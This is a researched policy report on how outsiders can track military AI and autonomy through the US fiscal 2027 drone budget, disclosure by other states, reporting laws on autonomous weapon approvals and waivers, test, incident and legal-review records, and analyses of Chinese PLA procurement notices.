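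The Pentagon has also had trouble identifying its AI spending. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the department's first inventory had found 685 AI projects. The inventory left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance funds, which probably cover many commercial software subscriptions. In 2023 officials said AI accounted for $1.8 billion of their budget request for the following year. The fiscal 2027 request contains $48.9 billion under headings with "AI" in their names, but $46 billion of that is for computing infrastructure, including data centres and portable computing units for use in the field, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

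### The fiscal 2027 autonomy request

The largest recent disclosure about autonomy is the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Much of it concerns the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which some documents call the Defense Autonomous *Working* Group. This small office took over the Biden administration's Replicator drone programme in 2025 and tests drones and control software with their manufacturers. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* calculated the increase at 24,070 percent.

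Only $1 billion of this was in the base budget, which Congress funds through annual appropriations. The remaining $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon put fast-changing technology and one-time increases in the reconciliation bill partly because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money.

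The Department of War's overview lists the same $53.6 billion under another name, "Drone Dominance", and divides it into five parts:

- $16.85 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles;
- $14.4 billion for defences against other people's drones, at more than 250 sites;
- $13.53 billion for "contested logistics", such as leased sites and thousands of modular containers;
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and control systems that let machines work together;
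- $4.32 billion for personnel, training, exercises and upkeep.

More than half of the money is for logistics and for shooting down or jamming drones. Whether either counts as spending on autonomy is debatable.

The figure of roughly $75 billion is a wider total. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Hurst told reporters the department wanted $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. Together these come to $74.6 billion, which explains the rounded figure in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

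The sums add up, but the descriptions of what they cover do not quite match. Hurst included counter-drone technology in the $21 billion, while the overview lists $14.4 billion for it within the $53.6 billion. Both amounts may contain counter-drone money, or Hurst may have been speaking loosely. It is also unclear whether the DAWG's $1 billion in base funding is part of the $21 billion.

The answer to "what does the United States want to spend on autonomy?" therefore depends on the question.

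| What the reader counts | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|
| The DAWG's share of the base budget | $1.0 billion |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion |
| That software, plus uncrewed systems and the people to run them | $25.7 billion |
| Drone Dominance without defences against drones | $39.2 billion |
| All of Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion |
| Drone Dominance and the DAWG's base funding | $54.6 billion |
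| Drones, counter-drone systems and related weapons | $74.6 billion |
| Drone Dominance and all spending under AI headings in the reconciliation request | $102.5 billion |

None of the rows is complete. The overview lists a $50 million uncrewed ship under "Maritime Superiority", and the munitions section refers to "advanced autonomous munitions systems".

The 24,070 percent increase is also misleading, because much of it comes from moving activities under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and sustainment. In fiscal 2026, when those efforts were scattered across the department, the Pentagon's request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, plus $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The $74.6 billion is about four and a half times that $16.5 billion total. This comparison is a much better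 guide than the growth of a single office, but it is also rough, because the categories may not match and the overview describes Drone Dominance as a "multi-year" investment.

The request could also mislead readers about how much money would go to research. The Pentagon asked for all $54.6 billion as research and development money, almost a sixth of the $343.7 billion research total in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), but a large part would buy equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, explained that research funds may pay for items as long as the department does not buy a large lot of one thing. Anyone comparing American and Chinese military research would need to know this before using the total.

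### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had approved almost none of this by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the defence spending bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27. Its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) lists $1 billion for the DAWG, matching the base request, and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force. The committee had no say over the other $53.6 billion, because reconciliation takes place outside the appropriations process.

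As the new fiscal year approached without a final bill, Congress passed a stopgap law that froze spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). At last year's level, the DAWG would receive about $226 million a year.

A draft bill released by Senate appropriators in November contained $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the office would get $4 billion, or about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. The senators argued in their explanatory statement that lasting programmes need annual funding rather than "one-time infusions of cash". They also noted that a stopgap law does not extend reconciliation money.

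The reconciliation bill looked very unlikely to pass. Newsroom America reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen". Beinart (2026, *Coons*) reported on 23 November that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time to pass one.

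Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the same bill was supposed to provide start-up money for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon has kept to its plans regardless. Vincent describes a memo of 30 November that sets a goal for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not legislate.

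The April request is good evidence of what the administration wanted but poor evidence of what American forces will have in 2028. A foreign analyst who read only the request would think that the United States was about to spend $54.6 billion through one drone office.

### Reading intentions from the money

The request does show the Pentagon's priorities. Officials put drones in the same special category as missile defence and critical munitions, and asked for more money to buy uncrewed systems than to buy the software that coordinates them. The entry for collaborative autonomy also mentions "intent-based tasking", which normally means that a person sets a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. Outsiders can reasonably conclude from this that the Pentagon wants a few operators to direct many machines.

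The $16.85 billion for uncrewed systems comes with no public list of models or quantities, so a reader cannot estimate how many drones it would buy.

Readers also can't tell from the entry whether a person would have to approve each target, because two drones that differ only in a software setting cost the same. Development of a new targeting mode might appear as a separate project in a justification book, which would at least show that the Pentagon was paying for it. But if the mode came as an update under an existing software contract, the budget might not change at all. The amounts also don't show where forces would use the drones or against whom. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure could support payroll systems or target recommendations.

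### What other states publish

Few governments publish anything like the American justification books. The table shows the smallest unit of spending a reader can usually find in each country's public documents.

| State | Main public documents | Smallest unit usually visible | Separate figure for military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Line lists and justification books | A project within a numbered line | Yes, under changing labels |
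| France | Budget bill and its performance annexes | A named equipment programme | Yes, for the defence AI agency |
| United Kingdom | Estimates, accounts and major-project data | A named major project | Only in occasional announcements |
| India | Demands for grants | A category of equipment | Yes, a small annual sum |
| Russia | Federal budget law | The open part of a budget subsection | No |
| China | Annual total; occasional white papers | "Equipment" as a whole | No |

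France comes closest to the United States in the budget detail it discloses. The annexes to its budget bill show the commitments and payments planned for major equipment programmes, often with the quantities due for delivery. Its military planning law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside about €5 billion for drones. The defence ministry created an AI agency in 2024 with a budget of about €300 million a year. That budget would not normally include AI that a manufacturer builds into a fighter or a missile, which would be part of the cost of the aircraft or missile.

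The British estimates that Parliament approves are broad. The government's yearly data on major projects are more useful because they usually give each named project's budget for the year and its whole-life cost, although the Ministry of Defence can withhold sensitive entries. AI spending mostly appears in announcements. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, though much of it will presumably go on networks and radios.

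India's budget papers divide capital spending into headings such as aircraft and aero-engines, naval fleet and other equipment. The defence ministry has reported setting aside 1 billion rupees a year, about $12 million, for AI projects in the armed forces. This equals about 0.015% of the 2025–26 defence budget of 6.81 trillion rupees, and India almost certainly spends more on AI through its research organisation and its purchases of drones.

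Russia planned to spend about 13.5 trillion roubles on "national defence" in 2025. The budget law includes a subsection for applied military research, but most of the detail is in secret annexes. Roughly 30 percent of all planned federal spending that year was classified. The long-term armament programme, which determines what the forces will buy, is also secret. In 2022 the finance ministry cut back the monthly spending data that outside economists had used to track the war's cost.

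China announces its total defence budget and the budget's growth rate each March. The 2025 budget was about 1.78 trillion yuan, 7.2 percent more than the year before. In its 2019 white paper, the government divided past spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment spending was about 429 billion yuan in 2017, roughly 41 percent of the total. That single figure covered research, testing, purchases, repair, transport and storage for every weapon in the Chinese forces.

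### Estimating Chinese spending on military AI

Outsiders who want a figure for Chinese spending on military AI have to estimate it themselves. A common method is to take an estimated total, such as all spending on equipment or military research, and multiply it by the share thought to go to AI, though both numbers are uncertain.

Even China's total military spending is highly uncertain. Its official defence budget for 2024 was about $230 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending at $314 billion, because it also counts items outside the official budget, and the Pentagon estimated $330 billion to $450 billion. Some American analysts reach much higher figures by adjusting for China's lower wages and prices, which makes sense for soldiers' pay but less so for advanced chips sold on a world market.

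Evidence for AI's share of defence budgets comes mainly from published contract notices, which are a skewed sample. Chinese military units advertise many routine purchases openly but keep sensitive ones off public websites, so an analyst may find contracts for office software but none for missile guidance. The word "intelligent" in a contract title can also be poor evidence that the purchase involves AI.

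If China spends $60 billion to $100 billion a year on equipment, and 1 to 4 percent of that is for AI, the AI portion is between $600 million and $4 billion. The top of that range is almost seven times the bottom, even though each assumption looks fairly modest.

Published estimates of military AI spending are imprecise. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a 2019 Georgetown University paper by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, estimated that China spent between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion on defence AI research in 2018. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 Georgetown paper by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, identified 343 AI-related contracts among tens of thousands of Chinese military procurement records from 2020, and concluded that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This figure falls within the earlier range but does not confirm it, because the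 first paper covered research and the second covered equipment contracts.

These papers made it hard to argue that Chinese military AI was trivial, or that it already took up a large part of the defence budget. They don't show whether China was outspending the United States, because the US figure is also uncertain by a similar factor. Both papers describe China before the boom in large language models, and the $1.6 billion figure is from 2020, so it isn't a current estimate.

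### The UN Report on Military Expenditures

States have an agreed format for comparing military budgets. In 1980 the UN General Assembly set up what is now the UN Report on Military Expenditures, which invites every government to submit its military spending for the latest year. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the figures. Participation peaked at about 80 states in 2002 and has since fallen well below that.

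The full form is a grid with columns that divide spending among land, naval and air forces and other categories. The rows cover personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development. Procurement has separate rows for types of equipment, including aircraft, missiles, ships, armoured vehicles, ammunition, and electronics and communications. Research and development has only two rows, one for basic and applied research and one for development, testing and evaluation.

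The form has no row for AI, software or uncrewed systems. A government that bought an armed drone would probably enter it under aircraft, and could enter targeting software under electronics, research or operations, depending on who paid for it. Two states could also enter identical drones in different categories and both follow the form. The United States could report its whole Drone Dominance request as development, because the Pentagon asked for development funding, while another state could report the same drones as procurement.

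Governments may add explanatory remarks, so a state could report its AI spending there without waiting for a new format. A new row for AI would need an agreed definition of AI and a rule for dividing the cost of a drone between its airframe and its software. Efforts to reform the report have mostly aimed to shorten it so that more governments might be willing to fill it in, rather than to add detail. The simplified version keeps only the main headings, and a state may now submit a single figure for all its military spending.

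## Weapon approvals, legal reviews, tests and incidents

The best evidence of whether officials follow a published policy would come from the approvals, waivers, legal reviews, test reports and incident reports that armed forces create as they develop and use a weapon. Most governments keep nearly all of these records secret. The United States does too, but US law requires the Pentagon to give Congress some of the information.

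### The paper trail of one weapon

The loitering munition in the earlier example, which searches a ten-kilometre square for one model of air-defence vehicle, could generate all five records in the American system. Senior officials would sign one approval before development and another before fielding. If these documents set out the missions, targets and surroundings the officials had in mind, an investigator could compare them with how troops later used the weapon. In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary might sign a waiver instead. Ten waivers in a year, for weapons already in development for several years, would suggest that officials were claiming urgency to avoid the review, though a single waiver in wartime would prove little.

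In the legal review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. They consider its expected use in general, so a favourable review does not make every later attack lawful. The review of this munition depends heavily on how often the software mistakes a lorry for an air-defence vehicle, so the lawyers need test results that measure this.

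A test report should give the number of trials, the errors and the conditions. If a munition never picks a wrong target in 300 independent searches, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below about 1 percent. That still allows for nearly ten wrong attacks in a thousand launches. The estimate holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so 300 searches without errors over desert would be a poor guide to how the munition performs over a snow-covered town.

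An incident report covers what went wrong after troops received the weapon, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle or a wrong choice that an operator caught in time.

### Sections 1066 and 1061

Two recent American laws deal with approvals and waivers. Section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Secretary of Defense must send it to the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of an online archive of AI laws, each report must list:

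- the systems that senior officials have approved for use under Directive 3000.09, with dates;
- the systems that have received a waiver of senior review, with dates;
- the systems still under review;
- the systems that did not win approval.

The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant. Each later report covers the time since the previous one, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

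Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act added a faster notice for waivers, which the Secretary must send to the same committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon or technology. It too must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The same section requires the Pentagon's annual lists to include weapons that have received a waiver of legal review, as well as those whose legal review is unfinished or ended in refusal, as the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, so the wider requirement was already in force when the first annual report fell due.

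A weapon that is exempt from senior review need not appear on any of the four lists, so a drone with an autonomous setting that the army says it does not intend to use could be missing. Section 1066 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon system". The report is supposed to cover deployment, but none of the lists has to include how many weapons the forces have, where they are or whether anyone has fired them.

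Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. A six-month waiver issued in early 2026 could appear in that year's report and then continue until 2029 without appearing again. They suggest requiring the Pentagon to give notice of each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

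No annual report or waiver notice appears to be public. Basumallik and colleagues described both requirements in July 2026, half a year after the first annual deadline, but did not mention the Pentagon delivering anything. Senior officials have also not said whether the United States has developed such weapons, which would be odd if a list of approved ones were in circulation. The committees may have received a report without publishing it, or the Pentagon may have missed the deadline. The second report is due at the end of December 2026.

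DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described the unclassified format as notable for public transparency. A committee could release the main report without having it declassified first. But section 1066 does not require anyone to publish it, and the Pentagon could put the most informative entries in the annex.

The section sets no penalty for a late report either, but Congress has other ways to apply pressure. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version of the next defence act would restrict travel by some officials until they meet set objectives.

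### Test reports

The Pentagon's most independent test reports come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The director reports to both the Secretary and Congress and publishes an unclassified annual report on major programmes. Since early 2022 the office has also prepared a restricted edition with details that the public one omits.

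In May 2025 Hegseth ordered this office to cut its staff by roughly half. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress has not settled the amount. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the office the added responsibility of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI perform as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. With a third of its former budget, the office would struggle to do that for dozens of programmes whose software changes every few weeks, and it would have less to publish.

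Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further by requiring the test director to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the forces could field it. A separate team would first try to jam, deceive or otherwise manipulate the weapon, and testers would repeat their work after any significant software update. Within 18 months of the bill becoming law, the director would have to publish on a public website standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together.

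If the Pentagon published its standards but not its results, outsiders would know how many errors it was willing to tolerate, though not how many a given drone made. That would still be more than any major military power now discloses, and foreign governments could compare the standards with their own.

Congress has already ordered some testing of AI outside weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of its "major" systems by January 2028. This could cover decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 department staff use it each year, so a targeting tool used by 200 specialists might not qualify. The team in charge must brief Congress on its progress but has no stated duty to publish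 the assessments.

### Incident reports and targeting records

Armed forces publish some accident investigations, which can describe the role of automation in detail. After one of Britain's unarmed Watchkeeper drones crashed near a Welsh airfield in 2018, the Ministry of Defence released an inquiry report explaining how the drone's software had aborted the landing and an operator had then cut the engine. An equally detailed report on an autonomous weapon would be far better evidence of what people and software actually do than any policy paper.

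Public incident reports usually follow a death or an expensive loss. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. An American advisory panel later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that its crews had learned to trust the software. If an operator had stopped the launch, the public would probably never have heard of the misclassification.

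Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to record these near misses in a new central repository of incidents. The repository would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting, but US civil aviation also has a public database of anonymised reports, while the repository's findings would go to Congress in a classified briefing at least twice a year.

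The bill would also require weapons to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, as far as practicable, so that investigators could check an attack afterwards. Unlike photographs and budgets, these records could show whether an operator had meaningfully reviewed each target. If a log shows that an operator confirmed 40 targets at one-second intervals, the human approval was probably a formality. A ten-minute pause would be weaker evidence of care, because the operator might have been doing something else. The logs would stay with the military unless it chose to release them or a court obtained them.

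### The fiscal 2027 act

None of these proposals is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the incident repository and the targeting records in the draft act it completed in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft draws heavily on a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats. The association's account does not mention Kelly's public test standards, so it is unclear whether the committee adopted them.

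The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would write a version of the two-stage review into law and extend it to AI capabilities. It would move the first review to before prototyping, which would cover some of the early work the directive misses. Each verification would be valid for three years, and the Secretary would report annually to the defence committees until 2037. The bill would also require a preliminary legal review and an updated one before fielding. But the research under secretary could "temporarily" waive the updated review, for longer than a year, if the system were being deployed in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. A weapon could therefore lack an up-to-date legal review during a war, when it would be most likely to kill people by mistake.

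The House took a lighter approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its committee version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and calls for procedures to identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. A draft from a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

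Senate Democrats then blocked the Senate version of the bill in mid-July over objections to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune told reporters that the act was ready to pass if it could be attached to another bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he took a procedural step the same day towards a package containing the act and a stopgap spending measure. The final text was not yet public, so it is still unclear whether it includes the repository and the targeting records.

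### Legal reviews under Article 36

Legal reviews are the most widespread of the five records outside the United States, at least on paper. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia. The United States, Israel and India are not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted, and Israel says that it reviews new weapons.

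Article 36 prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish anything. Outsiders have evidence of systematic reviews in only a small minority of the parties, including Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a booklet on its procedure in 2016, and Australia described its own in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. The Pentagon's directives and the US armed services' regulations on these reviews are also public. China and Russia do not appear to have published anything comparable.

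States publish the results of legal reviews much less often than their review procedures. American military lawyers published reviews of sniper ammunition and a combat shotgun in the 1990s, but no government is known to have published a full review of an autonomous weapon. One reason is that a useful review of an autonomous weapon would include its error rates and the conditions in which it fails, whereas the shotgun review revealed little beyond what anyone could learn by buying a shotgun and examining it. Governments also tend to regard reviews as confidential legal advice.

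Software updates can also make a review out of date, and Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon "new". If a government published only the dates of its reviews and the software versions they covered, outsiders would know whether reviews were keeping pace with updates, and the government would reveal very little about performance.

### Audit offices and parliamentary inquiries

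Auditors and parliamentary committees can make some of this material public even when a ministry would rather they didn't. In 2022 Britain's National Audit Office published a report on the Ajax armoured vehicle, whose noise and vibration during trials had put soldiers at risk of injury. Ajax is not an AI weapon, but the case shows that auditors can publish poor test results while a programme is still running. In 2023 a House of Lords committee examining AI in weapons questioned ministers and outside experts in public, and the government had to reply in writing. The inquiry produced a useful record of British policy but little about the approval or performance of particular weapons.

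The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government in 2024 and found only about 5 percent of them in the public algorithm register. Agencies can keep sensitive systems out on security grounds, so the register would be a poor guide to military AI even if civilian departments filled it in properly. Australia's audit office publishes an annual review of the cost and schedule of major defence projects, but the Department of Defence has withheld some delivery dates in recent editions.

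Legislatures in all three countries can ask why information is missing, and newspapers can report their questions. Outsiders have much less information about China and Russia. China's armed forces have their own audit office, which answers to the Central Military Commission and does not publish findings on individual weapons. In July 2023 the military's equipment department asked the public for tip-offs about procurement corruption going back to 2017, and the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers the following year. Russia's Accounts Chamber audits defence spending, but most of the results are secret. A Moscow court convicted a former deputy defence minister of embezzlement in 2025. These cases show that money was misused, but not whether a particular weapon passed its tests or whether a lawyer reviewed it.

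### Is it enough to inform legislators?

Many defence officials would argue that reporting to the legislature is enough. Members of the relevant committees can read classified material, summon officials and cut off funding. A public list of weapons refused approval would show rivals which technologies had failed, and a public test report might show them how to defeat the ones that worked. Officials may also write more candidly if they know a report will not be published.

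These are good reasons for withholding technical details, but they don't justify keeping everything inside a few committees. Legislators depend for information on the ministry they are supposed to check, and it may not give them facts they have a right to. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The government publicly acknowledged its part only in 2019, after journalists had uncovered it, and an independent commission concluded in 2025 that the ministry had failed to inform parliament properly.

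Voters are in a weaker position. A senator who reads in a classified annex that the Pentagon has waived reviews cannot discuss it publicly, so voters can't judge the waivers or the senator's response. Most members of Congress do not sit on the committees that receive the reports, and an individual member can learn little by asking, as Senator Gallego's unanswered letter shows.

A secret report to a congressional committee is more credible than a speech, because misleading Congress can end careers and sometimes leads to prosecution. But foreign governments cannot read the report, so it does not reassure rivals, even if it is accurate. China would have the same difficulty reassuring Washington with a secret report to the Central Military Commission.

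Governments could publish totals without the details. Since 2014, American intelligence agencies have released annual estimates of the number of people or groups targeted under some of their surveillance powers, but not the targets' names. If the Pentagon announced that it had approved nine autonomous weapons in a year, waived review for two and refused none, readers would learn that waivers were fairly common. They could not tell whether the lack of refusals meant that the services had prepared their cases well or that the panel approved everything it reviewed. A foreign government would also have to take the figure of nine on trust, though it could challenge it if it later found a tenth weapon on a battlefield.

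## Procurement notices, company records and research papers

A ministry can keep a test report secret, but to buy software from a company it has to tell the company what it wants. If it seeks bids from many companies, it usually has to publish the request. China's armed forces, which keep most of their rules on AI secret, have published thousands of requests for AI systems. These notices are good evidence of what Chinese units want to buy, but weaker evidence of what they use.

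### How analysts turn notices into evidence

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done the best-documented work on Chinese notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) starts from 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned arms companies issued between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Some were requests, which describe what a buyer wants, and others were awards, which name the winning company and often the price. The report relies mainly on awards, because a contract is stronger evidence than a request. The collection held 18,354 public awards for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones.

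The next step was a search of the contract names for 14 terms, including "unmanned", "algorithm" and "intelligent", which found 523 matches. Of these, 180 were discarded because they had little to do with AI. The word "learning", for example, had matched military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

They then coded each contract by purpose and supplier. Of these contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information operations and electronic warfare. They identified 273 suppliers, only 8 percent of which were on US sanctions and export-control lists.

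Finally, analysts should check a sample by hand, including some of the notices that the filter rejected. In this case, it rejected 17,831 awards. If 1 percent of those involved AI, the search missed about 178 contracts, and including them would raise the total by half.

### What the CSET studies found

*Harnessed Lightning* is now mainly of historical interest. Its 205 contracts with a listed price averaged about $240,000 and totalled about $49 million. *Harnessed Lightning* reached its much larger estimate of annual AI spending by applying the 1.9 percent share to China's whole equipment budget, which assumes that AI contracts are about as large as other contracts.

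In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou studied awards from 2023 and 2024. They used a much longer list of keywords and asked a language model whether each notice fitted their definition of AI. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. They found 2,857 awards, won by 1,560 organisations. They also used the language model to extract the winners and prices, and checked a subset of its output by hand.

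Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth $747,340 on average against $170,048, and received well over half of the known money. Whether private or state companies lead in Chinese military AI therefore depends on whether the analyst counts contracts or their value. The private share is probably too high, because the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions and expect that many have indirect ties to the state.

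The number of awards rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The rise could mean that the PLA bought more AI, or that it published more of its purchases.

In a follow-up, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) turned to requests and found more than 9,000 related to AI from the same two years. They concentrated on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Units asked for software to spot camouflaged people, recognise submarines by their sound and assess bomb damage. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

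Most of the targeting requests were for software to find, identify and track targets. Decision-support systems do this, but the same software could also guide an autonomous weapon. Some requests are hard to interpret because the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor is observing. For reasons like these, the paper does not count requests by purpose.

Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that units were experimenting. The paper found no requests for major weapons, and it could not establish whether troops adopted anything the projects produced.

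The table compares these studies with a count by Datenna, a commercial data company, in Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025).

| Study | Documents | Period | Related to AI | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Public equipment awards | April–November 2020 | 343 | 14 keywords, then reading |
| McFaul and colleagues | Awards | 2023–2024 | 2,857 | Long keyword lists, a language model, and a person where they disagreed |
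| Probasco and colleagues | Requests | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 | Keywords and a language model, then reading a large subset |
| Datenna | Tenders | Records since 2020 | 1,617 | Two keywords |

Datenna searched more than 850,000 records but found far fewer notices than Probasco and colleagues, presumably because it used only two keywords, which translate roughly as "smart" and "intelligence". The later study covered a longer period and used a wider definition, so the rise from 343 awards to 2,857 does not show that Chinese purchases of AI grew eightfold.

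### Requests for commercial language models

In 2025, PLA procurement documents began requesting DeepSeek's AI models by name. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, identified dozens of these documents over about six months. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The documents are a small share of PLA procurement, since the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day.

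NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters did its own search and found a dozen tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the same story, said Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. The overlap makes it very likely that PLA units were asking for DeepSeek, but the exact number is less certain.

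*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several requests in detail. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. A third request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. None of these descriptions shows how much a person would have to approve.

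Units also requested chips to run such models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 processors for research using DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies need a US licence to export these processors to China. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware made between 2023 and 2026, but could not establish how much of it the PLA uses. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) gives firmer evidence of one purchase, reporting that a university with close PLA ties had bought H200 chips in October.

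Two committees of the US House of Representatives cited PLA plans to use AI for medical records and clinical decisions as well as cyber training, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The CSET studies exclude medical systems, so they would miss the PLA's demand for medical AI.

### Which way the errors push an estimate

Secret contracts make estimates of Chinese military AI too low. About a quarter of the notices that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected were classified as confidential or secret. The proportion was 13 percent among competitive awards but more than half among statements of requirements, so outsiders could see more of what the PLA bought than of what it thought it lacked. Keyword searches also lower estimates, because notices for large weapons, like budget lines, may not mention the AI in the weapons.

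Counting requests as deliveries inflates estimates. A unit may announce plans to buy a system, ask for bids, cancel the competition and start again. A careless analyst could count these notices as three systems when the unit has none. Even a contract award does not prove that the supplier delivered something that works.

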